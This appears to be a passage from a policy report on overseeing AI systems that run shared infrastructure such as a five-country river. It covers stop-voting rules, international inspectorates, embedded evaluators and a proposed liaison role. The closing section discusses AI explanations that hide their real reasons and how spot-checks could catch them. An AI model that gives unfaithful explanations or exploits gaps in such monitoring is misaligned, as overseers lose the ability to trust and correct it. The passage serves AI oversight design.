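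These results assume that the overseers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. All five would probably receive their data from the same operator. If a faulty feed hides the problem from all of them in 5% of emergencies, no voting rule can catch more than 95%. If the feed raises a false alarm for all five at once, requiring a unanimous vote won't prevent a needless stop. SWIFT's overseers have the same weakness to some extent, because they study many of the same documents. At least one overseer should have instruments that the operator doesn't control.

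Governments may also vote according to their interests. If a fault sends extra water to one country, its overseer has a reason to call the fault harmless, and if stopping the system requires unanimity, that one vote keeps it running. If any one overseer can stop the system, a country that dislikes its allocation could do so to bargain for a better one. Majority rule makes both harder, though an alliance of three could still do either. Overseers might also disagree about what the system is for, as countries might over a climate target, and judging emergencies more accurately wouldn't resolve that.

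Voting also takes time. Suppose all five overseers recognise the emergency, and their decisions arrive after 2, 5, 10, 30 and 90 minutes. The system can be stopped after 2 minutes if one vote is enough, but a majority takes 10 minutes and unanimity takes 90. If harm would occur after 20 minutes, a unanimous decision comes too late. One solution is to let any overseer move the system into a tested fallback for a few hours, after which it restarts unless a majority votes to keep it off. Needless stops would still be common, but they would be short. The overseers have to agree beforehand on automatic limits for emergencies that develop in less time than a phone call takes.

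### Proposals for international oversight of AI

No international body can inspect or stop an AI system today. The best-known proposal is for an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for one that would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies use the results. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said soon afterwards that he was open to the idea.

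The UN has so far chosen something much weaker. Its advisory body on AI concluded in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that it was too early to recommend an agency with enforcement powers, though one might become necessary if the risks grew. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments, both limited to non-military uses of AI. The panel summarises research and has only one of the six kinds of authority, the power to advise.

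Even that met resistance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. China has supported a larger role for the UN and in 2025 proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. But it also stresses respect for national sovereignty in its statements on AI governance, so it might well object to foreign inspectors in its data centres.

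These objections have some force. Most of the leading AI companies are in two countries, which have little reason to let the others outvote them. An international body could also be slow, or could leak commercial and military secrets. But the case for outside oversight is stronger for infrastructure than for AI in general, because a foreign system can harm a country that depends on it for water or payments and can't easily stop using it. A government that can only refuse to buy the service has little control over it, as with satellites that cross every country's sky.

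The nuclear comparison is useful mainly because it shows what inspectors can do. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA checks on their nuclear material. Inspectors count it, seal containers and review camera footage. They try to detect any diversion before the material could be turned into a weapon, so they aim to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

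An inspectorate couldn't do that for an AI that can open a dam's gates in minutes. It could check before the AI goes into service that the limits work, attend drills in which staff take over, and confirm that the operator is running the version inspectors approved. An AI model is far easier to copy than plutonium, as critics point out, but that matters less for infrastructure because the valves and control rooms stay in one place and inspectors can see what is connected to them.

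The IAEA also can't enforce its findings. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declaration didn't match their samples. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could only report North Korea to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Those five have nuclear weapons and accept only voluntary inspections, which other countries have long resented. An AI inspectorate that exempted the United States and China would have a worse version of the same problem, because those are the countries it would most need to inspect.

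An arrangement like SWIFT's before 2026 seems more achievable. The Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China both joined a body led by Belgium, probably because it gave them information but couldn't bind any of them. If an AI ran shared infrastructure, the host country could keep the legal power to give orders, while overseers from the other countries received the same data at the same time and took part in inspections. These overseers couldn't force the host to act, but they would know when to switch to their own fallback.

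## What should a liaison between overseers and the system be able to do?

A liaison is a named person who links the operator to an outside overseer. The liaison should be able to check the state of the resource without relying on the system's own reports, and to reach someone who can stop the system within minutes. The operator should not be able to dismiss the liaison for reporting bad news. There seems to be no established post of liaison to an AI that runs infrastructure, so most of the evidence comes from people who do similar work in nuclear plants, banks and aircraft factories.

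Suppose an AI divides a river's water among five countries, each with overseers in its own capital. If the AI cuts the flow to one country's canal by a fifth overnight, the liaison tells that country's overseers what happened and why the operator's engineers think it was sensible. If the overseers lower the maximum permitted release, the liaison takes the instruction to the operator and checks that the new limit is in force.

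The liaison also explains each side to the other. An engineer may not know that a town fills its tanks only at night, and a minister may not know that a canal takes six hours to respond. A liaison could have helped ESA and SpaceX in 2019, when a paging fault hid follow-up messages about a possible collision.

### The nearest roles today

European law creates two posts that do part of a liaison's job. Under the AI Act, a company outside the EU that makes a high-risk system will have to appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative keeps the documents, answers regulators and must give up the post if the company seems to be breaking the Act, but need not follow the system's daily operation. Data-protection law requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who is the regulator's contact and reports to top management. The organisation may not dismiss the officer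 for doing the job. That protection is worth copying, although the organisation still chooses and pays the officer.

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work among their staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators, who would check that the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

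These evaluators check a company that builds AI, not an AI that runs a water supply. They can pass information out of the company, but nobody can use them to send it a binding instruction. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law has the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the proposal's evaluator could not block the release of a model.

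The early results are mixed. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and took no payment except free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic: in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

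However, readers cannot check much of the reasoning. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that Amodei had pledged to let evaluators publish key findings without editorial control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

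A water system's operator may have good reasons to redact information before the public sees it, but overseers need all of it from the liaison, because they have to decide whether to stop the system.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. METR has acknowledged such ties, and in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it did not intend to present its work as auditing or meaningful oversight.

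Whether an operator can revoke a liaison's authority matters most for infrastructure, because an operator that can withdraw access can end the check just when the liaison finds a problem. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A law could remove that fear. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). For now the arrangements are voluntary. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

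Who picks the evaluator also matters. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal that would bar financial ties and create a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose lenient ones. The assignment system is the more valuable part, because an evaluator who owns no shares in a company may still hope that it will hire them again.

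Governments can also put pressure on evaluators. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A liaison to five countries would need protection from such pressure by any of their governments.

### Four kinds of insider

Bennett, writing about how to regulate AI companies, argues that oversight depends on continuous attention to one institution by someone with wide access and deep knowledge of it. He thinks having an inspector's desk inside the building matters less than people assume. Four older arrangements provide continuous attention in different ways.

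| Role | What they can see | Who chooses and pays them | How long they stay | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | As much as a plant employee | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which recovers most of its costs from the industry | Traditionally up to seven years | Nothing alone, but the NRC can order a shutdown |
| Examiner stationed in a large US bank | The bank's books, staff and internal reports | A regulator, in some cases out of fees from banks | Usually about five years at most | Nothing alone, but the regulator can restrict the bank |
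| Boeing employee who certifies aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing's own designs and tests | Boeing, though the FAA must now approve each person | No fixed limit | Approval of the part they check |
| Non-voting liaison on ICANN's board | Board papers and meetings | A technical or government group outside the board | The group can replace them every year | Nothing |

The nuclear inspectors have the best access of the four. A plant must let them in as freely as it does its own employees, and its staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. Yet in March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the coolant.

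The leak had left signs for years. Rust and acid deposits clogged a radiation monitor's filters so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two. Reviews by the NRC and Congress's audit office found that NRC inspectors knew of several such signs but did not recognise what they meant. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had also misled the NRC about its inspections of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

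In late 2001, before the discovery, staff at the NRC's headquarters drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but then accepted FirstEnergy's offer to shut it down in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the company money. Even an inspector at the plant with perfect judgement might therefore have changed little.

Inspectors who work inside an organization can quickly start to think like the people they inspect, as bank examiners have. This process is known as capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not seen the financial crisis coming. Staff told him about excessive deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim relied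 on a small number of interviews given in hindsight, but the New York Fed had no reason to exaggerate the problem in a study it had commissioned itself.

Later cases suggest that the problem persisted. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on complex trades in 2012, and Senate investigators found that its main regulator had failed to notice when routine reports from the office responsible stopped arriving. The same year, the New York Fed dismissed an examiner, Carmen Segarra, who had concluded that Goldman Sachs lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors had pressed her to change the finding, which the New York Fed denied. A court dismissed her lawsuit on a point of law, without deciding whether her account was true.

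Moving examiners between banks should slow capture, but it also means losing knowledge. If a newcomer needs a year to learn a system, learning takes up half of a two-year posting but only a fifth of a five-year one. Five years seems a reasonable compromise, especially if the deputies change at different times from the liaison.

Boeing's arrangement was the least independent. For decades the FAA had appointed engineers at manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, and they reported to the FAA. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose these people and they reported to its managers. An FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees in the programme. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

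After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators for a House of Representatives committee found cases in which such employees knew of a safety concern and did not tell the FAA. A committee appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation, and it had a point, because the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. Congress kept delegation in 2020 but let the FAA approve each of these employees and made it illegal to interfere with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's later reforms had made retaliation harder but still possible, because managers could punish these employees through their pay or their place on a layoff list.

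ICANN's four liaisons sit with 16 voting directors, read most of the same papers and join the discussion, but have no vote. They are hard to capture because an outside group appoints them and can recall them, but the board can listen to them and do nothing. An independent review in 2018 recommended that the liaison from ICANN's security committee help the board keep a better record of what happened to the committee's advice. The model has had no disaster on the scale of the other three, though its liaisons also have far fewer problems to catch.

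### Blame without control

A person who works near an automated system but has little control over it can end up taking the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described this as a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A lamp on the control panel had gone out, so the operators thought the valve was shut, but the lamp only showed that the control system had ordered it to shut. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts stressed their mistakes, but a presidential commission also found serious faults in the plant's design, training and management.

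A liaison with a title but no power would be in the same position. Suppose the water AI floods a village at night, and journalists learn that the operator employs an "international safety liaison". The liaison received 400 automatic notices that week, one of which was about the gates, but had no separate gauge and no number to call except the operator's press office. The operator can still say it had appointed somebody to watch, and the overseers can ask why that person did not warn them.

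Such a post may be worse than none, because five governments would believe someone was checking for them. Elish's argument does not excuse everyone who works beside a machine. A liaison who saw a clear warning and had a working line to the control room but did not use it would deserve the blame. As with a grid operator on duty, blame should depend on what the person could have seen and done in time. The countries should therefore settle what the liaison can see and whom they can reach before they appoint anyone.

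### A liaison for a shared river

The liaison first needs measurements that do not pass through the AI. Each country could own the meter where water crosses its border, with separate power and communications. Sensors should measure the actual position of each gate, because a record of the AI's commands does not show whether the gate moved. At Three Mile Island, a control-room lamp showed only that a valve had been signaled to close, and operators did not realize it was stuck open.

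Simple arithmetic can then reveal a problem even if the liaison doesn't understand how the AI plans. The water that leaves a reservoir must equal

inflow + fall in storage.

If rivers bring 500,000 cubic metres of water into a reservoir in a day and its volume falls by 300,000, then 800,000 must have left. If the AI's records show deliveries of 720,000, then 80,000, a tenth of the outflow, is unaccounted for. Measurement errors of 3% would explain only 24,000 of that. The rest could be a leak, theft, evaporation or a false record, and the liaison has good reason to ask which.

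The liaison should also see every change to the AI and its limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that depend on the procedures around it. For example, an AI that manages a water system and passed its tests in January may be running under different limits by June.

The liaison also needs a direct line to the people who can stop the system. Suppose a wrongly opened gate floods the first village after 40 minutes. If the liaison takes 15 minutes to notice and confirm the error, and the control room needs 5 to close the gate, that leaves 20 minutes to get the message through. A call straight to the control room would take about two minutes, while passing the message through an embassy, a ministry and the operator's head office, at 10 minutes each, would take 30.

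The liaison probably shouldn't control the gates. Someone who gives daily orders can no longer judge the operation from outside, and each country would press the liaison for more water. But if nobody with authority answers the direct line within a few minutes, the liaison should be able to switch the system to its tested fallback for a few hours, the same short stop that any overseer could order.

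The overseers should jointly appoint the liaison for a single, nonrenewable five-year term. The operator can pay into a fund for the liaison's salary but should have no say in how much the liaison is paid. Dismissing the liaison should require a majority of the overseers and written reasons. The liaison should also have to wait, perhaps for two years, before taking a job with the operator. Even careful people face this kind of conflict of interest. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

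Floods can happen at any hour, so a deputy with the same powers has to be on duty whenever the liaison is not. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about six people, allowing for holidays and illness. A team the size of METR's at Anthropic could cover 100 of the week's 168 hours. This comparison gives an idea of how much more an infrastructure liaison would cost, though METR was not trying to provide round-the-clock cover.

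Finally, the liaison should write down each concern, when it was raised, who received it and what they replied. The operator should have to answer by a deadline, even if it decides to do nothing, so that advice can't go unanswered as it sometimes did at ICANN. The overseers should hold a copy of the record that the operator can't edit. After an accident, the record would show whether the liaison gave a warning, and would protect a liaison who did.

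Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry no weight in decisions, and Davis-Besse supports this warning. The five countries should therefore rehearse the whole sequence, from the liaison's first doubt to the closing of a gate, without telling the control room in advance which night the drill will happen.

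### When the AI explains itself

The most serious objection to the liaison role is that the liaison would understand the AI mainly through its own explanations. A modern system can produce a fluent explanation for any decision, but it may not give the real reason. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two AI models test questions with hints. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, the hint appeared in the written reasoning 25% of the time for one model and 39% for the other. Those models are now old, but UK AISI's recent tests suggest that newer ones are becoming harder to monitor in several ways.

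A liaison could also be captured by the AI. The AI would be available at every hour, patient and usually right, and after a year of good answers most people would stop checking them. Rotating liaisons would help less than rotating staff does in a bank, because the next liaison would be talking to the same AI.

The objection is right about a liaison who has nothing but the explanations. With separate instruments, the liaison can treat each explanation as a claim to test. If the AI says it cut a town's supply because a pump was failing, someone can go and look at the pump. Suppose 1 explanation in 20 is false and the liaison checks 10 at random each month. The chance of catching at least one false explanation is

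1 − 0.95^10,

or about 40%. Reaching 90% would take 45 checks. That is a lot of visits to pumps, but a staff of six could probably manage it.

Some explanations can't be tested this way. The AI might justify a ten-year plan by weighing hundreds of forecasts, and the liaison could confirm each number without knowing whether the plan was fair or wise. False explanations might also be concentrated in these cases, and random checks of pumps would never reveal that. In such cases, the liaison should tell the overseers that nobody has been able to check the AI's reason. The overseers can make the decision themselves, ask independent experts for a second plan, or let the AI proceed for one season within limits that prevent serious harm if it is wrong.
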